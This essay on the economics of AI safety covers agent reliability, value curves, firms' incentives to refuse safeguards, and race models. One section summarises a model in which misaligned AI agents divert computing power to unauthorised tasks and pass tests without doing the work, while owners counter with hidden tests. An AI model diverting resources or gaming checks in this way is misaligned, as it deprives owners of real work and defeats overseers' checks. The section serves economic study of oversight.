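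Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all in the general tasks, while accuracy rose much faster. The agents handled tool failures well but could go wrong when someone reworded a request. Recent models were better at predicting whether they would succeed, and they broke fewer rules. The most common violation in customer service was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

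The small gain in reliability understates what customers gained. An agent that goes from never completing a task to completing it four times out of five is more useful, yet its consistency score falls from 1 to 0.36. The newest models in the test, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also older than the GPT-6 and Claude Fable models now on sale. Still, if nobody can tell in advance which tasks an agent will fail, a customer can't stop checking its work because its average success rate has risen from 60 to 80 percent.

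### Why assistants came before autonomous agents

Coding assistants spread widely while they were still unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to programmers reading the code before it takes effect. An agent that gets 90 percent of tasks right can be helpful as a programmer's assistant but unacceptable as a replacement. Catalini, Hui and Wu add in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that the first popular AI products generated chat replies, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can check in seconds. Checking a week of an agent's work on a company's accounts might take an accountant days.

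Tests in a simulated shop show how much a reviewer can add to an agent's work. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave models 150 customer-service tasks at a seller of computer parts. In December 2025 the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40 percent of them. In one task a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database spelled as one word. Three models searched for the two-word name, found nothing and replied that the shop didn't stock the cards. Anyone who worked there would have spotted the mistake immediately, but without a reviewer the shop would have lost the sale.

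Businesses seem to have designed their agents with this in mind. Ritchie and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners in which 68 percent of agents in commercial use took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Short runs are quicker to check and, by the horizon formula, more likely to succeed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a US Census Bureau survey, 66 percent of the firms that had adopted AI used it to help workers with tasks, and only 2 percent had reduced employment because of it.

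Agents have become much more common since then. According to Borri and colleagues, requests in which a model calls an outside tool accounted for almost none of OpenRouter's tokens in 2024 and about half by April 2026. This does not mean that half of all AI work is unsupervised, because a programmer may approve every change an agent makes, and an agent uses far more tokens per job than a chatbot.

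Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms into deploying agents whose work nobody has checked, because the firm keeps the savings while others bear part of the risk. Their argument is theoretical, but the incentive is the same as for the company that drops its checker early because it pays only part of the cost of an error.

### What partial success was worth to Epoch AI

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six recent models on the kinds of tasks its own employees do. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. A benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to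 where a model falls on a particular customer's value curve.

A draft graded at 82 percent could be worth a lot or very little, depending on what it lacks. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours. If the model's draft leaves 18 percent of the work undone and takes an hour to read, the employee finishes in 2.8 hours and saves 7.2. But if the draft misses the main finding, the employee may have to redo the analysis and save almost nothing. Epoch's graders found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, so the drafts often lacked the parts that would take an employee the longest to supply.

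Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one job, analysing a data centre. An organisation that would otherwise hire a contractor for that job can save most of the fee, even though the work falls short of what it expects from its own staff. Buyers have different thresholds, so the same output can be good enough for one but not for another. The models also rated their own output above better work by people, so they can't reliably replace the human reviewer.

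Epoch tested a small number of demanding tasks at one organisation. Its results say little about routine office work, where buyers ask for less.

### The case that many uses are already served

Raffel thinks many customers already have the model they need. He cites the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Anthropic's Fable to fix a small fault in a web page. The model built its own system for running the page and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel suspects that a weaker model with the right tools would have done the job better. He also doubts that anyone who wants a taco recipe needs a model that can solve open math problems. For coding, he points to reports that open models running on home computers come close to the best closed models of late 2025.

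Usage figures partly support him. In December 2025 the best model on OpenRouter scored above 0.7 on the Intelligence Index, scaled here from 0 to 1. Half of all tokens went to models that scored 0.44 or less, and nine-tenths to models at or below about 0.6, so most customers chose not to pay for a better model that they could easily have switched to.

Customers kept upgrading during 2025. The median score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44, while the average price per token stayed about the same. Customers who were fully satisfied in January could have kept the same performance and paid much less by December. Some of them may have upgraded only because the new version cost no more than the old one. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

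A lead in performance also commands a high price only briefly, because customers who can wait a few months can get the same performance for a fraction of the price. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or halves roughly every three months. The cost of scoring 75 percent on one PhD-level science test fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the company's earlier GPT-6 Astra in November 2026 at about 15 percent of the cost per task.

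Profits offer Raffel more ambiguous support. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before, although models had improved greatly. This could mean that the improvements exceeded what companies needed, or that models were still not reliable enough for companies to stop checking their work. The survey can't distinguish between the two. Rising spending on AI also holds profits down. Atlanta Fed (2026) reports that American firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. For an employee who costs $100,000 a year, a gain of about 2 percent would cover the 2026 figure.

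*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that around the end of 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI in at least one part of the business, and 57 percent of those used it in three or fewer. Slow reorganisation could keep profits flat for years after the models are good enough.

### Many thresholds instead of one

The evidence fits a separate threshold for each combination of job and customer much better than a single threshold for AI as a whole. OpenRouter's customers used models with an average score of 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. They paid $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine marketing, 17 cents for translation and 16 cents for legal questions. The low price for legal questions suggests that most were simple queries, not work for which a law firm would be liable.

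Legal work has several thresholds, depending on what help the customer already has. Someone who can't afford a lawyer only needs a chatbot to be better than no help, while a company needs it to be nearly as good as the law firm it already pays. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds that the number of people representing themselves in American federal civil cases has risen sharply since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. It finds little sign that companies are hiring more in-house lawyers to do with AI the work they used to buy from law firms. It also finds that demand did not fall faster in the legal specialties where AI performs best.

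No study has yet followed individual customers closely enough to show how steep each of these thresholds is. The combined effect of the thresholds matters most to a developer that sells one model for all of these jobs. Suppose a model could earn $50 million a year from five equally valuable jobs. In one market, all five become usable as the score rises from 60 to 64. In the other, one more job becomes usable with each four-point rise from 60 to 80. A safeguard that lowers the score by two points would then reduce annual revenue by the following amounts.

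| Score before the safeguard | Yearly loss if the thresholds coincide | Yearly loss if they follow one another |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | $25 million | $5 million |
| 64 | $25 million | $5 million |
| 70 | $0 | $5 million |
| 80 | $0 | $5 million |

When a developer faces a series of capability thresholds, a safeguard never costs as much as it would at the steepest point of a single threshold, but it always costs something. A firm with one product might plan to cut its safety margin until the product is usable, then restore the margin once further improvement adds little value. A developer whose models are always close to being able to do another job never reaches that point, so it can always find a reason to postpone restoring the margin.

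Falling prices make this worse. If the price of a fixed level of performance drops 13-fold in a year, a job that earns the developer $10 million now will earn only about $800,000 by next year, unless customers buy much more of it. The developer therefore can't rely for long on revenue from thresholds it has already crossed.

Other effects of a long series help safety. The $5 million is all of the developer's income at a score of 62 but only a tenth at 80, so a larger developer can better afford the same safeguard. It can also limit some safeguards to the products that need them, for example by requiring approval for an agent's payments but not for its translations. It can't do this with a training change that weakens the whole model.

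The next thresholds may also depend more on reliability than the earlier ones did. Developers could sell chatbots that made frequent mistakes because users read every answer. A company that wants an agent to issue refunds overnight will ask how often it refunds the wrong amount, and won't buy it if the developer has no good answer. This gives developers a commercial reason to reduce failures that customers can see and that cost them money, but not to reduce harms to third parties.

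## How the slope of the value curve changes one firm's choice of safety

A company that sells an AI product can decide whether a safeguard pays by comparing the income it would lose with the accident costs it would avoid. A simple model shows how the slope of the value curve affects that comparison. The model leaves out rivals, who increase the income a firm loses when its product performs worse, and legal standards, which can remove the firm's choice.

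### What the firm compares

Let c be the product's capability without safeguards and s the level of safety that the firm chooses. Safeguards at level s lower performance by t(s) and cost k(s) in money. An accident happens with probability q(s) and costs the firm L. If V is the value curve,

profit = V(c − t(s)) − q(s) × L − k(s).

When the firm can adjust safety in small steps, it usually does best where

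−q′(s) × L = V′(c − t(s)) × t′(s) + k′(s).

The prime marks stand for rates of change. The left side is the accident cost that a little more safety avoids. The right side is the cost of that extra safety, which is the income lost through weaker performance plus the money spent directly. The firm should add safety as long as the left side is larger.

V′, the slope of the value curve, multiplies only the performance lost to a safeguard. A steep curve therefore makes a safeguard expensive if it weakens the product, but doesn't change the cost of one that only requires spending.

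### The same safeguard at three levels of capability

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that handles refunds for online shops. Its yearly income in millions of dollars is

V(c) = 100 / (1 + exp(−(c − 90))),

where capability c is an index with no upper limit. Income is $0.7 million at a capability of 85, $50 million at 90 and $99.3 million at 95. Each year there is a 20 percent chance that fraudsters trick the agent into paying out large sums, which would cost the company $40 million. A safeguard that blocks doubtful requests cuts this risk to 5 percent, so it saves 15 percent of $40 million, or $6 million a year on average. It also turns away some honest customers, which lowers capability by two points.

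| Capability | Income without safeguard | Income with safeguard | Income lost | Adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | $0.7 million | $0.1 million | $0.6 million | Yes |
| 88 | $11.9 million | $1.8 million | $10.1 million | No |
| 91 | $73.1 million | $26.9 million | $46.2 million | No |
| 94 | $98.2 million | $88.1 million | $10.1 million | No |
| 97 | $99.9 million | $99.3 million | $0.6 million | Yes |

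The company refuses the safeguard at every capability between about 87.4 and 94.6. At a capability of 91, even a safeguard that removed the whole risk would cost $46 million and save only $8 million. At 97, the company would adopt a safeguard that cut the risk by just two percentage points.

At 85, however, the company loses money either way, because its income doesn't cover the average cost of accidents. If it could wait, it would launch at about 87.6, when its income first exceeds $8 million, and by then it does better without the safeguard. A company adopts the safeguard on the lower flat stretch only if it has to operate before it earns much, as driverless-car companies do when they test on public roads. Uber weakened its safeguards during such tests, though not to earn income from customers.

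The $40 million includes only what the company pays. If an accident did $400 million of harm in total, the safeguard would prevent an average of $60 million of harm a year, more than the $46 million it costs the company at a capability of 91. The company would still refuse it.

### If the loss grows with sales

Many accidents become more frequent or more expensive as more people use a product. Tsoy, for example, assumes that the number of accidents rises in proportion to the amount of text a language model processes. Suppose an accident costs the refund company 40 percent of its yearly income instead of a fixed $40 million. The company then keeps an average of 92 percent of its income without the safeguard and 98 percent with it, so the safeguard pays only if it lowers income by less than about 6 percent.

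At a capability of 97, the safeguard lowers income by 0.6 percent, and the company adopts it. At 91 it lowers income by 63 percent, and at 85 by 86 percent, so the company now refuses it at 85 too. The value curve is almost flat in dollars at 85, but each extra point of capability multiplies the company's small income by about 2.7. When losses grow with sales, the company's choice depends on this proportional slope, V′/V, which is greatest at the bottom of the curve. The company refuses the safeguard at every capability below about 94.6.

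This refusal is easy to reverse because, at 85, the safeguard lowers the company's average profit by only about half a million dollars. The company would adopt it if each accident also carried a fixed cost of $3.6 million, such as a legal settlement.

### If customers want the safeguard

Shops may prefer an agent that fraudsters can't easily trick. Suppose the safeguard still lowers capability by two points, but customers value the added reliability as much as three points of capability. The net gain of one point raises yearly income by $1.1 million if the product starts at 85, by $15 million if it starts at 91 and by only $0.06 million if it starts at 97. In each case, the company also saves $6 million on accidents. The safeguard is now most profitable on the steep part of the curve, where the company rejected it before.

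Customers don't have to value the safeguard that highly for the company to adopt it. At 91, reliability worth 1.7 points is nearly enough, because the savings on accidents cover the remaining loss of income. If reliability is worth only one point, the company loses $23 million in income and rejects the safeguard. Near the threshold, a small difference in how customers judge a safeguard can decide whether a company adopts it.

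Safety training made the language model InstructGPT more appealing to customers. According to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, most of OpenAI's customers preferred it to similar-sized models without that training. But they were choosing the whole product, so their preference doesn't show that they would have paid for each safeguard in it. OpenAI could have sold the helpful model without its content restrictions.

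### If safety costs only money

Now suppose the safeguard is a team of people who check refunds for fraud after the agent approves them but before the bank pays them. If the team works quickly enough, the agent performs as well as before. The company hires the team if it costs less than $6 million a year, whether capability is 85, 91 or 97.

Tsoy's model belongs to this case, because its firms reduce accidents by collecting more safety data. If accident costs fall in inverse proportion to the amount of data, a firm trains on twice as much data when its market is four times as large. The same data lowers the expected accident cost of every sale, so a firm with more sales benefits more from it. A steep value curve can therefore increase this kind of safety spending, because crossing the threshold brings in many more customers.

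Before the threshold, the company's income is $0.7 million, so it would have to ask investors to pay for a $5 million fraud team. They may prefer to spend the money on capability.

### If an accident destroys future income

A serious accident can close a company. Suppose the refund company would lose $300 million of future profits as well as the $40 million. The safeguard would then save an average of $51 million a year, more than its cost even at 91. At 97, the company would give up as much as seven points of capability for the same reduction in risk, compared with a little over four if it had no future profits to lose.

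Two theoretical papers also connect caution with having more to lose. In *Safety vs. Performance (2024)*, an established company risks more damage to its reputation than a newcomer, so it has to meet a stricter safety standard, which can make its model perform worse. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)*, a disaster permanently ends the profits of two AI developers. That prospect limits how much risk the leading developer takes, but it still advances at full speed to a chosen distance beyond the point where its technology is safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up.

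Future profits can also be a reason to refuse a safeguard. They make a company cautious only if it can use the safeguard and still survive. Suppose investors will close the refund company unless it earns at least $50 million this year. At a capability of 91, it earns $73 million without the safeguard and $27 million with it. The company is therefore certain to lose its future profits if it uses the safeguard, but has an 80 percent chance of keeping them if it doesn't.

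### If safety takes time

While a company works on safety, it can either stop improving the product and keep selling the current version, or keep improving the product and hold back sales until the safety work is done. Suppose capability normally rises by one point a month and the safety work takes three months.

| Capability at the start | Income lost by halting improvement | Income lost by holding back sales |
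|---|---|---|
| 85 | $24.8 million | $1.0 million |
| 91 | $6.7 million | $22.5 million |
| 97 | $0.02 million | $25.0 million |

At 85, halting improvement costs the most because the whole rise in income arrives three months late. The company eventually loses three months of income at the top of the curve, or $25 million, less the small amount it earns during the halt. At 97, a halt costs almost nothing because further improvement would add little income. Holding back sales costs little at 85 and much more at 97.

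If the safety work saves $6 million, the company at 85 should do it as long as its engineers can keep improving the product. If the same engineers are needed for both jobs, the company would refuse the safety work, because halting product improvement would lose it $25 million. A company much further below the threshold would eventually lose the same amount from a halt, but so much later that it might give the loss less weight.

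How much a firm loses from a delay also depends on how far ahead it looks. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI developer that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Most of the model's numbers, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development goes at full speed, are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one policy, the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the development path it would otherwise have taken, and uses any leftover computing power for more safety research.

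Under this policy, customers lose all the value they would have received in the first two years, but only 13 percent of the value over five years. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work. Delay reduces the five-year value fairly little because the developer's computing power quadruples every year. If the developer starts a year late, it can do the same research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half.

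A cheaper version of the policy spends seven and a half months on safety research and gives up 4.1 percent of the five-year value. That figure assumes safety research is as productive as the forecasters' judgements imply, but nobody has measured its productivity. Gan also measures the service's value to customers, not the developer's profit. A developer that needs to repay its investors within two years could not afford the first policy.

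### Why the best choice can jump

So far, the refund company could only accept or refuse a single safeguard. Suppose it can instead give up any number of points from zero to five, and each point halves the chance of an accident, so two points still cut the risk from 20 to 5 percent. If each accident causes a fixed loss of $40 million, the company's best choices are as follows.

| Capability | Points given up for safety | Yearly accident risk |
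|---|---|---|
| 85 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 87.4 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 87.6 | 0 | 20% |
| 91 | 0 | 20% |
| 94 | 0.7 | 12% |
| 97 | 2.4 | 4% |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1% |

Between 87.4 and 87.6, the company goes from maximum safety to none. Above about 92.8, it gradually restores its safeguards as capability becomes less valuable.

The jump occurs because compromises are unprofitable near the lower end of the steep stretch. At a capability of 88, the first point given up costs the firm $7 million in income, the second $3 million and the third about $1 million. After giving up three points, the firm has lost nearly all its customers and still has a 2.5 percent risk of an accident. It would do better to keep the customers and accept the risk, or to give up on sales and make the product as safe as possible. The condition for the best level of safety holds at about 2.9 points, but that is the least profitable choice. A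 firm that relied on this condition without comparing the alternatives could therefore choose badly.

Economists have found similar jumps in other decisions. *Structural analysis of optimal investment for firms with non-concave revenues* identifies tipping points, called Skiba points, for firms whose revenue curve becomes steeper over part of its length. Two almost identical firms should follow different investment plans if they start on opposite sides of such a point. Jing and Radner (2004), in *Nonconvex Production Technology and Price Discrimination*, show that a monopolist may leave gaps in its range of products when the cost of quality rises unevenly. Ordinary calculus can miss such choices. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, analyse firms with a method that doesn't need smooth curves.

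Jumps make a firm's behaviour hard to predict from its response to small changes. With the original two-point safeguard and a capability of 91, the company would refuse the safeguard even if its loss from an accident rose from $40 million to $300 million, but would adopt it at $310 million. An observer who saw no response to the increase to $300 million might wrongly conclude that the company didn't care about accident costs.

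### When more capability lowers a firm's value

In the examples above, greater capability always raises the company's profit, even when accidents become more expensive as sales grow. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a company that buys AI for its own use and shows how greater capability can lower its profit. The company has reason to give a more capable system access to more data and more power to act, so an attacker who takes control of the system can do more damage.

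The company chooses how widely to use AI, α, and how much to spend on security, d. Its profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α / (α + d)] × λαθ − d.

Here θ is the system's capability and μ is how well the company has prepared its work for AI. The squared term is the cost of reorganising. The fraction is the chance of a successful attack, which rises with wider use and falls with security spending. The damage from an attack is λαθ, where λ is high if the company poorly controls what its systems can reach.

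If λ is 1 or less, the company uses AI more widely as capability improves. If λ is above 1, the company uses AI less as capability rises towards λ, and more once capability passes λ. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. When λ is above 1 and capability is still below it, a better system also lowers the company's value, even if the company spends the optimal amount on security.

Choi illustrates the result with four industries, setting λ for each according to its average cost of a data breach. The company can keep an old system with a capability of 0.5 or upgrade to one with a capability of 2.

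| Industry | λ | Value with old system | Value with new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.71 | 2.30 | 3.42 |
| Industrial | 1.14 | 1.86 | 1.96 |
| Financial services | 1.25 | 1.76 | 1.69 |
| Health care | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.50 |

The retail and industrial companies upgrade, while the bank and the hospital keep the old system. If the hospital halved λ to 1 by limiting each AI system to the records it needed, the new system would be worth 2.36 and the old one 2.00, so the hospital would upgrade too. It would gain more from these controls than from the upgrade, provided the controls didn't cost too much.

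For such a company, a safeguard that reduces capability may cost nothing. If a hospital's AI is already capable enough to lower the hospital's value, a slightly weaker version is safer and more profitable. By contrast, the refund company at 91 loses $46 million by giving up two points.

However, Choi's productivity term is linear, so the model has no usability threshold. If the upgrade made a hospital's unusable system usable, the gain could easily outweigh the extra damage from an attack. The paradox is therefore more likely on the flat parts of a value curve than on the steep part.

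Choi's main assumption, that companies give more capable systems more access, has only indirect support. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 74 percent of organisations gave AI agents more access than the agents needed. That shows poor controls, but not that access increases with capability, and Choi found no data that measure this. The industry figures are also only illustrative, because Choi set λ to 1 at the worldwide average cost of a breach, and a different starting point would move industries from one side of the line to the other. Competition could also push a company to upgrade when it would otherwise refuse.

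Even a company that keeps its old system may use it too much, because it doesn't pay for all the harm to customers and partners. Choi calculates that if a bank's breaches do as much damage to outsiders as to the bank itself, a regulator who could control only how widely the bank used the new system would cut that use from 1.84 to 0.26.

### How far lost output disciplines misaligned AI

Some safety failures directly reduce what a company produces. If an AI agent spends its time passing tests without doing the work the tests are meant to check, its owner loses output and so has a commercial reason to stop it. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks how far lost output can limit such behaviour when the owner can't directly control how the agent uses its computing power.

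Pinter's agent values both the firm's expected profit and a score it earns from an unauthorised task. It diverts computing power to that task until one more unit would cost as much in profit as it would add to the score. Further diversion becomes less attractive as the agent diverts more, because the computing power left for useful work becomes scarcer and each unit of it more valuable. Firms also hire fewer workers, so wages fall and useful work becomes more profitable. In one of Pinter's examples, diverting half the computing power raises the value of the last useful unit by about 74 percent.

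But the restraint works only because the agent cares about profit. An agent that valued only its score would divert everything, however much output the firm lost. In that case, only the owner would have a reason to act.

Diversion can also weaken the restraint. Pinter assumes that the more computing power agents divert across the economy, the more likely they are to cause a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income. The disaster would reduce profits but not the agents' scores. Agents that expect a disaster therefore have less reason to do useful work, so they divert more, which makes the disaster more likely.

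With one set of numbers, the same economy can settle at a diversion rate of 3 percent or 87 percent, depending on what agents expect one another to do. These numbers are extreme, since they include a disaster that destroys 99 percent of output. To find more plausible ones, Pinter asked four leading AI models for estimates, three times each. Their central estimates imply that agents divert between 1 and 7 percent of computing power and that the yearly chance of a disaster is between 0.1 and 1.3 percent. With these estimates, fear of disaster adds almost nothing to diversion.

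The estimates are weak evidence that lost output keeps AI agents under control. The low diversion rate came mostly from AI models' answers about what agents would do if there were no risk of disaster. Two of the 36 alternative scenarios the models supplied imply yearly chances of disaster of about 68 and 83 percent.

Owners in Pinter's model can also pay for checks, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for work it hasn't done. These checks increase useful output, so an owner would pay for some even without any concern for safety. But each owner ignores how its own agents affect the risk to everyone else. Pinter finds that people would be better off if all firms moved a little money from computing power to checking.

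An S-shaped value curve would change how strongly the loss of output restrains an agent from diverting computing power. In Pinter's model, useful computing power always becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer, so an agent never diverts all of it. On an S-shaped curve, an agent that cared about profit would have a strong reason not to divert computing power near a usability threshold, because a small drop in performance would lose the firm many customers. Well below the threshold, the firm would have few customers to lose, so lost output would do little to restrain the agent, and the owner would have little commercial reason to pay for checks.

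## How competition for first place adds to the pressure

The refund company in the single-firm examples had no rivals. At a capability of 97 it adopted a safeguard that cost two points, because it lost only $0.6 million of income and saved $6 million on accidents. Now let a second company sell an equally good agent in the same market, which is worth about $100 million a year. Shops can switch easily, so each company's share depends on its lead over the other, d, in points of capability:

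share = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

Two evenly matched companies earn $50 million each. If one adopts the safeguard and falls two points behind, its share drops to 12 percent and its earnings fall by $38 million. Its yearly profit after accident costs is as follows.

| | Rival has no safeguard | Rival has the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Company has no safeguard | $42 million | $80 million |
| Company has the safeguard | $10 million | $48 million |

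The company earns more without the safeguard, whatever the rival does. Yet each company would earn more if both adopted it than if neither did.

### Market steepness and rank steepness

Market steepness, the slope of the value curve, is how much more customers pay in total for a slightly better product. Rank steepness is how much a firm gains by being slightly ahead of its rivals. Between 95 and 97, the refund market is almost flat because shops would pay hardly any more for the better agent. Rank steepness between the two companies is still high, because shops pick the better agent when prices are equal. A monopolist just below its usability threshold faces a steep market but no rank steepness, because it has no rivals.

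Rank steepness varies. If shops cared only a tenth as much about the gap between the two agents, a company that fell two points behind would keep 45 percent of the market. It would lose $5 million of income but save $6 million on accidents, so it would adopt the safeguard.

Most models of AI races include only rank steepness. They fix the size of the prize, so better technology changes who wins it but not how much it is worth.

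### Close rivals take more risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) models the extreme case, in which even the smallest lead wins everything. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then avoids a disaster with probability s. If the disaster happens, every team gets nothing.

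Teams may also care who wins. Enmity, e, measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. At 1 the two are equally bad, and at 0.4 the rival's victory is 40 percent as bad. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the result for teams that know one another's capabilities. If the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, the leader chooses

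s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

To overtake a leader that is Δ ahead and has safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is also its chance of enjoying the prize. If it accepts defeat, its payoff is (1 − e) × s, where e is enmity. The leader can raise its safety until those two payoffs are equal, which happens at s = Δ / e. With an enmity of 0.8, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50 percent chance of disaster. A leader that is only 0.1 ahead faces an 87.5 percent chance.

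More teams make close finishes more likely. In *Racing to the Precipice*, if capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. With two teams, halving the enmity lowers the chance to 42 percent. The paper also reports that teams can create more danger when they know more about one another.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* uses a gentler contest, in which a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the firms' performance added together. A firm that performs 10 percent better than its only rival wins 52 percent of the time. Each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety, and

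odds of avoiding a disaster = A × (computing power for safety)^α / performance^θ.

The exponent θ represents the safety tax. When it is high, better performance makes a system much harder to keep safe.

In this model, the effect of helping a firm that has fallen behind depends on θ. When θ is low, subsidising computing power for the weaker firm improves safety more than giving the leader the same subsidy, because a firm that is far behind cuts corners to catch up. When θ is high, helping the weaker firm narrows the gap, and both firms neglect safety to win. A moderate subsidy then does less harm if it goes to the leader, and at very high values of θ it is best to subsidise neither firm.

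Subsidising the more careful firm can also backfire. If it is only somewhat more careful than its rival, the rival may respond by cutting safety by more than the careful firm can make up for. A very large subsidy to one firm makes a disaster unlikely, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured firm can turn to safety. But this works only because the prize is fixed. If customers also paid more for a better product, the favoured firm would have a reason to keep spending on performance after its rivals had dropped out.

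The researchers did not prove these results. They solved the model by computer for many combinations of numbers and checked that the pattern held.

### Racing or waiting for safety to catch up

Firms in both of those models choose once and cannot react to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms adjust their speed continuously, from zero to a maximum of 1, while safety research raises the level of capability that is safe at a slower speed g. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm is above that safe level. A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns

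profit = exp(αA − βB).

Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's progress. Equal progress by both firms raises profits at the rate α − β, so the model includes some market steepness as well as competition between the firms.

What the firms do depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens a pair of firms that race ahead of safety.

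| Hazard | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race |
| Between the two limits | They may race or keep pace with safety |
| Above (1 − g)α | Permanent racing is no longer stable, but keeping pace is |

When g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Greater danger therefore makes firms in this model more careful, because they lose their own future profits in a disaster.

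The middle range has a width of (1 − g)β, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. In one of the paper's examples, where the hazard is 0.9, two level firms that keep pace with safety are each worth 16 percent more than two that race. But a leader that slowed down until a racing rival caught up would lose about 1.5 percent of its value, so it keeps racing, and both firms stay in a worse outcome that neither can escape on its own. Faster safety research and more patient owners both make restraint easier to sustain.

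Secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms see a rival's new model only when it goes on sale, a firm can race in private and build a lead before anyone responds. In the middle range, restraint can then last only if the delay before release is short enough.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, removes the option of waiting for safety research. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger comes from developing new technology, not from having it. A firm keeps going as long as further progress raises its profits faster, in percentage terms, than it adds risk. If firms see at once when a rival stops, they go at least as far as a monopolist would, but stop no later than a firm that always believed its rival was about to stop.

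Both firms may race until disaster is certain if each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, or if each thinks its rival is likely to be a fanatic who would never stop. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster news of a stop can make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for its rival to stop first.

These results seem to contradict the claim that information increases danger, but the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can't offer to hold back if the rival does too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* cites another model in which public knowledge of capabilities reduces risk, except when rivalry is fierce and cutting corners on safety almost guarantees victory.

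### Three labs, 18 months or 69

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of an AI race comes from the contest itself. In the model, three labs develop AI from the point where it automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power goes to capability research. Five percent always goes to safety, and the rest serves customers. The labs ignore income from customers when making this decision, so the model has rank steepness without market steepness.

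A lab's chance of winning the commercial prize depends only on when it finishes compared with the others. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the prospects of all three, but each lab counts only its own third of that loss. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up. Gan calculates how much one more month of delay would reduce the hazard, and a racing lab accepts the delay only if that reduction exceeds

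N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, and π the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The sensitivity of the contest, κ, measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning.

Nobody has measured κ, so Gan infers it from an assumption that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. At that pace, another month of delay would reduce the hazard by 8.3 percent. With three labs and a discount rate of 0.25 percent, the first term of the formula accounts for only 0.75 points of that. Competition for first place must account for the other 7.5 points, and since Gan also assumes that π is one half, κ must be 0.075. At that value, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with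 33 percent if all three are level.

Gan then removes the contest, the labs' neglect of each other's losses, or both. Removing both gives a common rule that sets one research share for all the labs to maximise their joint payoff.

| Case | Computing power for research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but each lab counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
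| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first achieves 63 of those points, or 91 percent of the reduction. But if the labs already count all the danger they create, removing the contest lowers the risk only from 33 to 6 percent, or 39 percent of the reduction. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent. The order matters because the contest and the labs' undercounting of danger multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same gain, including a gain in its odds of winning.

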